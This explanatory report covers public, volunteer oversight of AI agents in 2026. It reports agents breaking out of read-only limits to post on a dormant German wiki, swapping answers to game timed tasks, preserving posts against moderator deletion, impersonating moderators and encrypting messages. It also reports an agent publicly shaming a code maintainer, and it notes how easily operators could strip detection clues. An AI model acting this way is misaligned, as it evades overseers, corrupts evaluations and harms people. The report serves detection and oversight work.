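# Crowdsourced Public Oversight of AI Agents on the Open Internet

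## What is public oversight of AI agents, and what must it achieve?

Public oversight of AI agents is scrutiny by people who neither built the agents nor run them, and can observe them only from outside. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as posting, editing or running code, over many steps with little human direction. In 2026 such agents appeared on wikis, code repositories and social sites, where volunteers were often the first to deal with them.

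An early case occurred on Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, when a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several of its own. Volunteers there review every new article, and on 6 March some of them recognized the writing as AI-generated and flagged it. The account soon replied that it was an agent built with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act autonomously. An editor blocked it. According to *TomWikiAssist*, an account of the affair in the newsletter The Wikipedian, one of the new articles could have passed a casual review, so detection depended a good deal on the reviewers knowing what AI writing looks like.

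At least two parties are behind an account like this one. The developer is the organization that built the model the agent runs on, here Anthropic. The operator is the person or organization that started the agent and can stop it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines these roles a little differently. It also counts the people who build the software around the model as developers, and it splits the operator's role between a deployer, who runs the system and serves it to others, and a user, who gives it instructions. When someone runs an agent on a personal machine, the deployer and user are usually the same person, and outsiders need to know who can switch the agent off.

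TomWikiAssist's operator was a technology executive at a financial firm, according to Gizmodo. According to *The Interrogation* (2026), a post by TomWikiAssist on its own blog, the operator set a general direction, the agent picked the articles, and the operator learned of the edits when Wikipedia's editors did. An agent's account of itself is weak evidence, but Gizmodo also reports that the agent chose its articles and made changes without human approval. If that is right, only strangers were checking the edits.

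Misbehavior is any conduct by an agent that breaks a site's rules or the law, harms others, or goes against what its operator or developer intended. TomWikiAssist broke Wikipedia's rule against using a language model to write new articles but, as far as anyone can tell, stayed within what its operator had asked for. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a worse case, in which an agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and published a blog post shaming the human maintainer after he rejected it. The operator later released the agent's instructions, which had not explicitly called for such a post.

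The public has to rely on traces, the public records that an agent leaves behind, such as edits, posts and log entries. A patient reader can learn a surprising amount from one. Wikipedia's editors twice tried to halt TomWikiAssist with a known countermeasure, which worked the first time and failed the second. One editor checked the public history of the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

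### Who else is watching

Developers monitor their own systems and can see far more than outsiders can. Chan and colleagues point out that whoever deploys an agent generally has access to all of its outputs, while the provider of a website or tool knows only about those that reach its own service. Members of the public see even less, because they see only what the website chooses to publish. However, a developer that monitors its own systems is checking itself, and it decides what to tell everyone else.

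*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiring independent experts to verify a developer's safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information", including model internals, training processes and interviews with staff. It calls assessments based on public information valuable but insufficient. Regulators have the legal power to demand records that volunteers can't see and to impose penalties.

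The public looks amateurish by comparison. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) treats audits by ordinary users as a new kind of third-party audit, far less structured than expert audits. Nobody appoints the participants, sets their scope, or requires them to report.

Political science has two terms for part of this contrast. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *The Bureaucracy*, summarize a 1984 argument by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz that the US Congress can watch government agencies in two ways. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents and holding hearings, which takes a lot of resources. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups look for problems. According to this theory, legislators prefer fire alarms because other people do the monitoring and the legislators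 can still claim the credit.

Public oversight of agents is only partly like the fire alarm described in the theory of congressional oversight. In that theory, Congress builds the alarm by giving citizens access to information, standing to challenge decisions in court, and help in organizing. Congress also has both the power to respond and a reason to do so. A volunteer who finds a stray agent has only a page history and perhaps an administrator who is online at the time.

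### Six steps

For a stranger's attention to change anything, six things have to happen in turn.

1. The conduct is visible: it leaves a trace where outsiders can read it.
2. Someone notices the trace.
3. Someone recognizes it as the work of an agent.
4. Someone verifies it, establishing that the trace is genuine and that the agent did what it appears to have done.
5. Someone attributes the agent, that is, establishes which operator or developer it belongs to.
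6. Someone with power acts.

AI agents can act in public view without anyone noticing. OpenAI's agents spent roughly two months on a largely dormant German programming wiki in 2026 (Fortune, 2026), whereas TomWikiAssist chose Wikipedia, where people read every new article. It can also be hard to verify that an agent was involved at all. In August 2026 the technology site 404 Media received an email, supposedly from an agent called Kudzu, that offered its own failure to earn money as a story. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) treats it as one of many messages "purporting" to come from agents, and a recipient can establish little more than that. Some Wikipedia editors likewise wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person playing a prank. One replied that it made no difference to how they should proceed. That is true for blocking an account, but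 anyone who wants a developer to fix a fault in its model needs to know that a model was at fault.

The agent made attribution easier for Wikipedia's editors by posting its alleged operator's name without being asked. But they could not be sure the name was right, and Wikipedia strictly enforces a rule against revealing users' identities. Administrators had the power to block the agent from Wikipedia and did so, but it kept posting on its own blog and on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Because a site can remove an agent only from its own pages, stopping the agent altogether requires action by its operator or by a developer willing to cut off the model.

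Sociologists of law have described a similar chain in ordinary life. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* follows an injury through "naming" (the victim perceives it), "blaming" (the victim holds someone responsible) and "claiming" (the victim demands a remedy). Many injuries never reach the last stage, so the number of disputes that reach court is a poor measure of how many injuries occurred. For the same reason, the number of agents the public has caught is a poor measure of how many have misbehaved.

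The arithmetic is simple and rather discouraging. Let p₁ be the probability that the conduct is visible, p₂ the probability that someone notices it given that it is visible, and so on, each step conditional on the steps before it. The probability that the whole chain succeeds is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

If every step succeeds 80% of the time, P is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% per step, P is about 53%. To catch and stop 80% of cases, each step would have to succeed more than 96% of the time. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a process can fail in most cases even when each step usually succeeds.

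A bigger crowd improves only some of the steps. If enough people join to make noticing certain and the other five steps stay at 80%, the overall chance of success rises from 26% to 33%. More people may also help with recognition and verification, if some of them know things that the others did not. But they can't help with conduct that left no public trace, and they don't give anyone the power to act. The overall chance of success can't exceed that of the weakest step, so if outsiders can attribute only one agent in five, oversight will succeed at most one time in five.

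Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact rate for the whole chain if each rate is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. But people tend to estimate each step separately, as an average over all cases, and multiplying those averages is safe only if the steps succeed or fail independently, which they probably do not. Suppose 80% of misbehaving agents are careless and hide nothing, so that every step succeeds, while the other 20% are careful and defeat every step. Each step then succeeds 80% of the time on average, and so does the whole chain, whereas multiplying the averages would give 26%. However, the agents that oversight misses in this example are all the careful ones.

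### For and against relying on the public

The public's most obvious asset is its size. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched the social network X for signs of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a system's makers or users did not intend. They looked for posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that contained screenshots of AI systems or links to shared chats. The search matched 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model kept 183,420 of these as possibly relevant, and a stronger one scored those out of nine, with 895 reaching the threshold of five. After the researchers merged duplicates, 698 incidents of scheming or related behavior remained. The researchers needed no investigatory powers or cooperation from any AI company.

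The collection is impressive, but it has two limitations. Only about one in two hundred of the posts that passed the first screen survived the scoring, so someone other than the crowd had to filter a large number of posts. Many of the people posting were also describing a system they were using themselves, so they were closer to operators than to bystanders. The maintainer of matplotlib, who encountered an agent without inviting it, is a better example of a member of the public.

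The public also knows many different things. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues from case studies that ordinary users detect harms that formal audits struggle to find, because of their experiences and the setting they are in. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) likewise reports that expert-led audits often miss serious problems that users spot soon after release. This research concerns systems such as search engines and translation tools, where the person who encounters a fault is often the person it harms. An agent talking to other agents on an abandoned page harms nobody in particular, so I expect the public's advantage to be smaller there.

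Public oversight must also be independent. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who revealed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed the most, at 19%, followed by industry regulators at 16%, the media and auditors at 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, at 6%. People with no official duty to look for fraud evidently find a lot of it. But employees can see a company's books from the inside, and strangers on the internet have no such view of an AI developer, so journalists are a closer comparison. The study also found that employees who spoke up tended to end up worse off, which is a reason not to rely on goodwill for detection.

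The first argument against relying on the public is that it sees little of what AI agents do. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI from open sources, rates transcripts that users share as highly feasible to collect. It rates the feasibility of collecting evidence that an AI system is copying itself across computers as low from open sources and high with regulatory access. So some of the most alarming conduct is among the hardest for outsiders to observe. Chan and colleagues add that harms may be delayed or diffuse, showing up only across many cases over a long time. Someone who looks at a single edit will not find those harms.

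Outsiders who want more evidence soon need the developer's permission. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Public oversight is therefore most independent when it relies on the limited evidence available without the developer's permission.

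The public also has no authority over developers or operators, and no duty to keep watching. Volunteers can take weekends off, but an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day", as the Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Of the objections, the missing duty seems the hardest to answer with better tools, because putting more public data on a site doesn't help if nobody has committed to reading it.

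### What early users meant by oversight

Early adopters of agents were arguing about oversight within days, but they meant different things by it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, compared the Reddit communities r/openclaw, where people discuss running agents with OpenClaw, and r/moltbook, where they discuss the social network for agents. The study covers 865 posts and 1,868 comments from 30 January 2026, when both communities became active, to 6 February. A topic model, which groups texts by the words they share, sorted the threads into three topics, and a single analyst then matched each topic to a theme such as human control, security or reliability.

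In r/openclaw, human control made up 55% of the discussion and delegating tasks 35%. In r/moltbook, human control made up 20% and reliability 79%. The distance between the two communities was 0.42, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Members of r/openclaw who wrote about control meant permissions, spending limits and ways to undo damage. Members of r/moltbook worried about how to interpret what an agent posts and who is responsible for it.

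The 79% figure is somewhat doubtful. The topic that most resembles Moltbook talk has "agent", "human", "post" and "people" among its most common words, which hardly suggest a concern with reliability, and Shi and DiFranzo themselves describe the community as concerned with legitimacy and trust. The finding that the two groups differ is better supported, since a second method of grouping the texts gave nearly the same distance between them.

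None of the study's themes concerns scrutiny by strangers. Members of r/openclaw asked how an operator keeps control of an agent, and the better operators do this, the less there is for the public to catch. The questions in r/moltbook are closer to the ones Wikipedia's editors asked TomWikiAssist, about what was speaking and who would be responsible for it.

Strangers were checking one another's work online long before AI agents appeared, and three of their practices are relevant to overseeing agents. In patrolling, volunteers routinely check new edits, as on Wikipedia. Crowd rating lets many users vote on, flag or annotate a contribution. Some crowd rating systems also use bridging, which ranks contributions by the approval they get from people who usually disagree. A bounty is a payment to outsiders who report a valid flaw.

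## How did volunteers find the agents that were using public websites in 2026?

DseWiki, a dormant German programming wiki about 25 years old, had hardly any active users when OpenAI's agents used it in 2026. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In May and June, the agents left about 18,000 posts there. The public learned of them on 4 September from *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026), by a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective. Within days, other outsiders found what looked like traces of the same agents on other sites.

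### A dormant wiki fills up

The agents were working through timed research tasks. Each task was a series of questions, usually five, with answers somewhere on the web. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes, and then very little time for each remaining question. Agents benefited greatly when another agent had already found the answer. OpenAI had meant the agents only to read the web, but they found a way to write to it.

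The earliest attempt to edit a public wiki that Von Arx and colleagues know of was on 11 May, on a site other than DseWiki. The agents first succeeded in editing DseWiki on 24 May. They began by posting lists of links that were useful for their tasks, which is also what spammers post. According to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), a human moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and cleaned it up.

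For almost three weeks, that moderator was the only person known to have noticed anything. The moderator saw the traces within nine days and had the power to delete them. But nothing in the published timeline suggests that the moderator knew AI agents were responsible, and it would have been hard to tell from a page of links.

The number of edits rose sharply on 16 June. The agents began addressing messages to one another, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week, or roughly 19 every 15 minutes. In an average 15 minutes that week, DseWiki received about as many edits as in the previous ten years. A simple alarm for unusual activity would have detected the increase, but nobody had installed one. A moderator was still deleting pages, and on 19 June one agent noticed the deletions and made a backup copy meant to survive them.

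DseWiki publishes its visitors' internet addresses, which is presumably how outsiders could later tell who else had been reading. Addresses linked to OpenAI first appear on 21 June. The agents abruptly stopped editing on 22 June, after editing on 26 of the previous 30 days, and resumed only for a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Thirty-three OpenAI-linked addresses visited on 26 June, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity that the researchers attribute to people at OpenAI.

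Von Arx and colleagues conclude that OpenAI discovered the message board and probably shut the agents down. The timing fits, but the run may have been about to end anyway. There is also some evidence from inside the company. In the first Reuters story, which Geo News carried as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept quiet about it. Willison quotes this passage.

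In a separate incident in July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published their final reports on that attack on 26 August. Neither report explicitly mentions the wiki. The Nightingale report came out nine days later.

The detection lag therefore depends on who did the detecting. Counting from 24 May, the moderator reacted after 9 days, visitors from OpenAI arrived after 28, and the public found out after 103. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, describes the activity as undetected until late August, which is true only of outside researchers. By then the agents had been gone for about eight weeks. The title also overstates the duration, since the dated edits on DseWiki span about 40 days.

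### Searching for places instead of posts

After the attack on Hugging Face, the researchers set out to learn whether agents had left traces elsewhere on the internet. They tried several methods and do not mention following a tip. In the method that Willison quotes from their appendix, they asked Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list the kinds of website that an agent with restricted access might still be able to write to. The list included "Forums, bulletin boards, early wikis", and they used a script to probe each category further. When they asked for the best-known examples, the second wiki in Kimi's answer was an old program of the type that DseWiki appears to run on.

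Von Arx and colleagues suspected an agent that could write in very few places, and asked where it would have gone. Moderators normally work the other way, from a suspicious edit to whoever made it. The researchers' method takes little effort and needs no cooperation from a developer or site owner. But it can find only sites on the list of candidates, and the researchers had asked for the "top" examples that "come to mind". They found DseWiki, an obscure wiki, because its software was well known. A home-made forum that was absent from language models' training data would probably have stayed hidden.

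After the researchers found the site, much of their work was reading. The moderator had properly deleted some pages, which would have destroyed the evidence on them if DseWiki didn't keep its edit history. The researchers used that history to restore most of the deleted pages, but DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and a few pages are permanently lost.

The researchers then published a copy of everything they believed had come from agents, with personal information removed. Readcan browse it by day, page or agent name, or download all of it, without visiting the original wiki, which would publish their own addresses. They can't use the download to check whether the researchers correctly separated agents from people, because it leaves out all human activity except moderators' deletions of agent posts. To check that, readers have to go back to the wiki.

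### What the wiki could not tell them

Von Arx and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They could see only what the agents had written on the wiki. Agents like these also produce a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, but that text stayed inside OpenAI. The posts show agents swapping answers, but they are poor evidence of why any particular agent did so.

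The researchers also could not determine whether the tasks were part of training or testing. If the agents were only being tested, the cheating made the test results unreliable. If they were being trained, OpenAI may have been rewarding answers copied from the wiki, and later models could have learned to do the same.

Outsiders also don't know how many agents took part. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), which compares the wiki incident with the Hugging Face one, reports about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 self-given names. Simon warns that these names are not authenticated participants. An agent could use several names or share one with other agents, and Von Arx and colleagues found agents impersonating the site's moderators. The number of edits is also approximate. Stanciuc's early report gives more than 15,000, and the Nightingale report gives about 18,000 posts.

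In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the official investigators could estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, because they had seen far more of the agents' records. But the fullest records are sealed, and Simon complains that much of the material reached the public "already selected, summarized, and in places redacted by others". So outsiders could check the thin record of the wiki incident for themselves, but had to take most of the much richer account of the Hugging Face incident on trust.

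How the agents came to settle on this wiki is also unknown. Willison guesses that training may have reinforced its use, so that later agents started out knowing to look there, and he would like OpenAI to confirm this. If he is right, agents could next gather on any site where an early agent happens to succeed, and a list of likely sites would be of little help in predicting which one.

### How the search spread

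The report came with its data. Within hours of the story breaking, Willison had turned the data into a database that anyone could search in a web browser and had noted hints that the agents had used many other wikis.

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was just as quick, and within a few hours of the report's release he was sharing sites that it had not mentioned. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for traces of the other agents, such as the odd names they gave themselves and the phrases they reused. "This could be like one island," he told Axios, and he began to think about how to find the others.

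Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that shares its findings on the chat platform Discord. About a week after the Nightingale report, Swarmchasers said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

By 10 September Reuters had reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Three had posted theirs on social media and three had shared them privately with the news agency. *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (2026), the Reuters story as Geo News carried it, describes what they looked for:

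- strings of data identical to ones on the German wiki, left on other sites at around the same time;
- identical or similar usernames attached to the messages;
- attempts to answer the same obscure demographic questions, for example about how common cancer is in Iowa.

In some cases they could also trace the activity to internet addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

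Many of the sites were as little used as DseWiki. They included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers, and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that the agents made close to 30 edits to the chemistry wiki between May and July. Other researchers found more than 100 messages on sites for storing and sharing plain text.

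Agents also left traces other than messages. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found one in the public usage statistics of a link-shortening service at Vanderbilt University, which showed tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news link. Statistics pages like this are public mostly because nobody thought they needed to be private, and few people would think to check them for agents.

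Volunteers soon looked beyond the wiki agents. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, uses public records that the attacking agents left online and that were still there over two months later. Hugging Face confirmed that the contents matched its own findings, but had not known about the list of web addresses the team recovered.

The nonprofit laboratory Transluce published two investigations of its own in September, including one on government websites, and then gave volunteers a blog where they could publish theirs. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists three posts on the blog by 14 October. One describes agents that analyzed a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from a well-known AI test. Another reports what may be a new kind of task, searching old newspapers across five archives. Neither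 post identifies the model or the operator. The third names several models that tried to get past website restrictions while taking public tests, but notes that the evidence does not establish that any succeeded.

These posts are more cautious than most of the headlines, and some of the activity they record may not be misbehavior. An agent that searches old newspapers could be doing what its operator asked, with the archives' permission, and a volunteer who sees only the traces can't easily tell. Recording this activity is still useful because a later investigator may be able to connect it to something else.

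### Who the volunteers were

A Washington Post article, which WCBM's *Citizen Sleuths Expose the Rogue AI Big Tech Hid* (2026) quotes at length, describes the volunteers as an informal network of hackers and researchers, so calling them "the public" is a little misleading. Most were young, worked at small start-ups or nonprofits, or hunted for agents in their spare time.

Several of the volunteers already knew the subject well. Thomas Larsen, one of the four people who wrote the Nightingale report, had also co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI might develop. Spencer Kitts, another of the four, worked on the report as a contractor for Nightingale. Andrew Yoon, whose count of affected sites Reuters reported, works for CivAI, a nonprofit in California. So some of the volunteers had jobs that gave them time to look for agents. The owners of the affected sites were mostly not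 involved.

They also had opinions about AI risk. Larsen told Axios that *AI 2027* had "undersold" how misaligned AI systems would be this early. A researcher who expects to find dangerous agents may read too much into an ambiguous post. Publishing the data is a good remedy because people who expect otherwise can read the same posts, but it would work better if more of the people checking had no prior interest in AI risk.

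"I should never be the one reporting any of this to anybody," DeGraff told the Post. He said it was wild that he was finding new things when he did not work for a federal agency run by experts. His complaint is fair, since he had no obligation to look at a university's link statistics.

### How solid the finds were

Axios reported that the new finds were typically a handful of posts, that much of the material lacked independent confirmation, and that nobody had traced most of the new sites to a company at the time. Volunteers could read what an agent had posted but could not see who was running it. Reuters could not verify every claim either, although all the investigators it spoke to agreed that there were more than ten sites.

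Their totals varied a good deal beyond that.

| Who counted | Sites | Where the count appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Russell DeGraff | at least 10 | Geo News |
| Swarmchasers | at least 14 | Axios |
| Andrew Yoon, CivAI | 18 | Geo News |
| Sydney Von Arx's group | 23 | Geo News |

These people counted different things. Yoon counted previously undisclosed sites that the agents used between May and July, Von Arx's group counted "credible finds" on unreported sites, and Swarmchasers counted sites with "likely" activity. A site with two doubtful posts could therefore be on one list but not another without anyone having made a mistake.

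Von Arx told Reuters that "We have no idea how much is out there." There is a standard way to make a rough guess, which ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one search finds n₁ sites, a second search finds n₂, and m sites are on both lists, then the total number of sites is about

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The estimate assumes that the second search should find the same share of the first list as it finds of all sites. Yoon and Von Arx gave list sizes of 18 and 23 sites. If 16 sites were on both lists, N would be about 26, and the two lists together would hold 25 of them, almost all. If only 6 were on both, N would be 69, and the lists would hold 35, about half. These overlaps are invented, but anyone with the full lists could calculate N from the real one.

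Even then the estimate would probably be too low. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every site is equally easy to find. But most investigators seem to have started from the same wiki and followed the same kinds of clue, so they would tend to find and miss the same sites.

The clues also differ in strength. Two unrelated agents are very unlikely to produce an identical string of data by chance, but similar usernames could be a coincidence. A shared question is weaker evidence than it looks, because different companies can give their models the same questions. For instance, the volunteer post on public tests lists models called MiniMax, GLM and Grok, which come from three developers.

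From 4 September onward, anyone could copy the published strings onto another site as a prank, so a match is much more convincing if the site's history shows that the text was there before then. The investigators Reuters describes looked for text from around the same time as the wiki posts.

The site owners are best placed to settle these doubts because they may have private server logs. Reuters contacted the teacher, the two Polish technology workers, and the owners of the game wikis and the text-editing site, but none replied. Because these sites had been neglected, agents could use them and nobody was available to confirm what had happened there. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the link shorteners, did respond and said that OpenAI had been in touch about "possible activity" on its site.

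By 19 October the volunteers were well known enough to appear on public radio. KASU's *Swarmchaser describes hunting down rogue AI bots* (2026) introduces them as people who search for AI systems that "have broken free of restrictions imposed by their human creators". That description is accurate for DseWiki, but for many of the smaller finds it goes beyond what the volunteers knew, since someone who can't identify an agent's operator usually can't say what restrictions the agent was under.

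### Why it worked

The volunteers relied mainly on public histories. DseWiki had kept the agents' posts, the deletions and the visitors' addresses for three months without anyone requesting it. Relying on public histories also biases what volunteers find. They found agents on wikis, text-sharing sites and link shorteners partly because those services let anyone see what others have done. If other agents met in private chat channels during the same weeks, the searches of September 2026 would not have found them.

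The agents also made themselves easier to find by identifying themselves as OpenAI's, reusing their odd names, and writing in plain language. This was partly luck, but there is reason to expect some of it again. The agents were writing for one another, and if an unfamiliar agent can find and understand a message, a volunteer usually can too. However, agents that share a secret in advance can hide what they write from everyone else. Some of the records from the Hugging Face attack were encrypted, and the team that recovered them had not decoded everything when it published.

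Sharing the data probably helped volunteers find the agents more than any single clue did. If the Nightingale researchers had published only their conclusions, Wiedermann-Möller would have had no names or phrases to search for. They shared their data too, and within six days Reuters had six sets of findings to review. But a published list of giveaways also helps operators who want to avoid notice. An operator could remove the names and repeated strings in an afternoon, and the next volunteers would have to start again by searching the kinds of site that agents might use.

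AI sped up two parts of the search. A language model suggested where to look before anyone had found a trace, and an AI agent did the matching once volunteers had something to match. One person could cover in hours what might have taken a team weeks. But checking a match still takes human judgment and, ideally, a reply from the site's owner, and AI has sped up that part much less. If a list of candidate sites grows faster than people can check it, it will contain more and more unconfirmed entries, which is roughly what Axios found in the first week.

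Finally, a few people started looking for AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face. In May, nobody had a particular reason to search old wikis for them. The change seems to have greatly shortened the detection lag. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), a report on the Swarmchasers website, describes agents that ran on Tencent's cloud platform from 28 September to 8 October. The volunteers put questions to those agents, so they must have found them within about ten days, compared with the three months that outsiders had taken on DseWiki. However, the new traces were on urlquery.net, a public service for scanning web addresses, and the volunteers already knew to watch it because Transluce had reported finding agents there on 23 September.

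## How can an outsider tell that an account is an agent, and whose it is?

The DseWiki agents were unusually easy to identify because they reused odd names and wrote that they belonged to OpenAI. Most accounts reveal much less, so recognizing an agent and identifying its owner are separate tasks. Writing style and posting times can help show that an account is an agent, but identifying its owner usually requires evidence about the computers the agent runs on.

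### How well people recognize AI accounts

An early experiment, *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024), put people and AI accounts together on a social network running Mastodon software. The researchers wrote ten personas and ran them on three language models of the time (GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude). Participants knew that both humans and bots were present, but not how many of each. Over three rounds of discussion, they correctly identified whether another user was a human or a bot 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The choice of persona affected their judgments far more than the choice of model.

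Those models are long obsolete, but people have done no better against newer ones. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each participant hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Models have improved a good deal since GPT-4.5.

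Practice helps people recognize AI writing, though. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to judge whether 300 nonfiction articles were written by humans or AI. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for their own writing was wrong on only one article. Similarly, reviewers who knew what AI writing looks like flagged the TomWikiAssist account within days. But a two-line comment contains far less evidence than an article. Identifying AI-written text, as the annotators did, also doesn't show that an agent runs the account, because a person could have pasted the text in.

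A statistical test of writing style runs into similar trouble with short texts. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, compared 73,899 posts and comments on Moltbook with 189,838 from Reddit communities on the same five topics. Emotional words made up 4.3% of the average Moltbook post and 7.6% of the average Reddit post. That looks like a usable clue, but posts vary widely on both sites, and the two averages are only d = 0.66 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width and are equally common, the best possible cutoff sorts a post correctly with probability

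Φ(d/2) = Φ(0.33) ≈ 63%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For comments, d is 0.34 and the figure falls to about 57%. Combining many features would do better, but no single one of this size is good enough to accuse anyone.

An account's behavior over time reveals more. The busiest Moltbook account in the study produced 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, about 300 a day, whereas the busiest Reddit account produced 216. But frequent posting doesn't prove that an account is automated. Twitter used posting frequency to define automated activity and sometimes classified people as bots as a result, according to *Not all who are bots are evil* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2022).

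### Four months on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They were running a field experiment on persuasion and did not tell the forum. Some of the accounts claimed invented identities, including a trauma counselor and a survivor of sexual assault.

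According to the researchers' draft paper, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, which were posted under invented names. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers in March 2025 and told the members in April.

The silence is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. The forum's rules bar members from accusing one another of arguing in bad faith, so some may have kept their suspicions to themselves. The researchers also said they reviewed each comment before posting it, so the accounts were less independent than an agent, and a person could have caught obvious slips. Still, these readers examine arguments closely for fun, and they had four months. But they were judging the argument and had no particular reason to examine who was making it, whereas Wikipedia's reviewers were checking new articles for problems.

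### People posing as agents

The usual error among Moltbook visitors is the opposite one, assuming that every account is an agent. In *Moltbook was peak AI theater* (2026), Heaven describes a widely shared post calling for private spaces where humans could not read what agents wrote. A person advertising an app had written it. The security company Wiz examined the site's database in February 2026 and found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. It also found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script.

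Moltbook tries to establish who owns each account. According to Goyal and colleagues, the owner typically publishes a "claim" post on another social network, which links the agent to a person. This works reasonably well for identifying the owner, but it doesn't show who wrote any particular post.

Many accounts also fall somewhere between a person typing and an agent acting alone. An owner writes the instructions that give an agent its interests and manner, and can also tell it what to post. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Li, which found that only a minority of active Moltbook agents were genuinely autonomous. Goyal and colleagues could not separate autonomous agents from the rest in their own data, which did not include each account's model or instructions. Their measurements of how agents write therefore probably include some human writing. A volunteer could likewise mistake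 a person's joke for a model's fault and report it.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

If misbehaving agents are rare, even a skilled judge will mostly flag accounts that have done nothing wrong. Suppose 1% of a site's accounts are misbehaving agents, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of all other accounts, which belong to people and well-behaved agents. About 85% of the flagged accounts would then be flagged wrongly.

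Out of 10,000 accounts, 100 are misbehaving agents, and the judge flags 90 of them. The judge also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. That makes 585 flagged accounts, of which 90 are guilty, or about 15%. In general, if b is the share of accounts that are guilty, s the share of guilty accounts that the judge catches, and f the share of innocent accounts wrongly flagged, then

share of flagged accounts that are guilty = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

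Changing one number at a time shows which improvements are worth having.

| Change to the example | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The judge catches every misbehaving agent | 17% |
| The judge wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent accounts instead of 5% | 65% |
| A second, independent judge of equal skill must agree | 77% |
| Half of all accounts are misbehaving agents | 95% |

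Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more of the guilty accounts, which makes little difference. A second opinion also helps a lot, although requiring both judges to agree means catching only 81 of the 100 guilty accounts. The 77% figure also depends on the judges making unrelated mistakes. If both distrust formal English, they will wrongly flag the same formal writers, and the second opinion will add little.

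The last row helps explain why the volunteers succeeded in September. On a wiki that normally gets two edits a year, almost any burst of activity is suspicious, so even a crude test works well. On a busy forum, the same test would overwhelm moderators with complaints about real people.

### Tracing a fleet to Tencent

Once an outsider is fairly sure that agents are involved, asking whose they are can mean asking who owns the computers, who is operating the agents, or who developed the model. The agents that the Swarmchasers volunteers found on Tencent's cloud in October 2026 show how far public evidence can go in answering each question.

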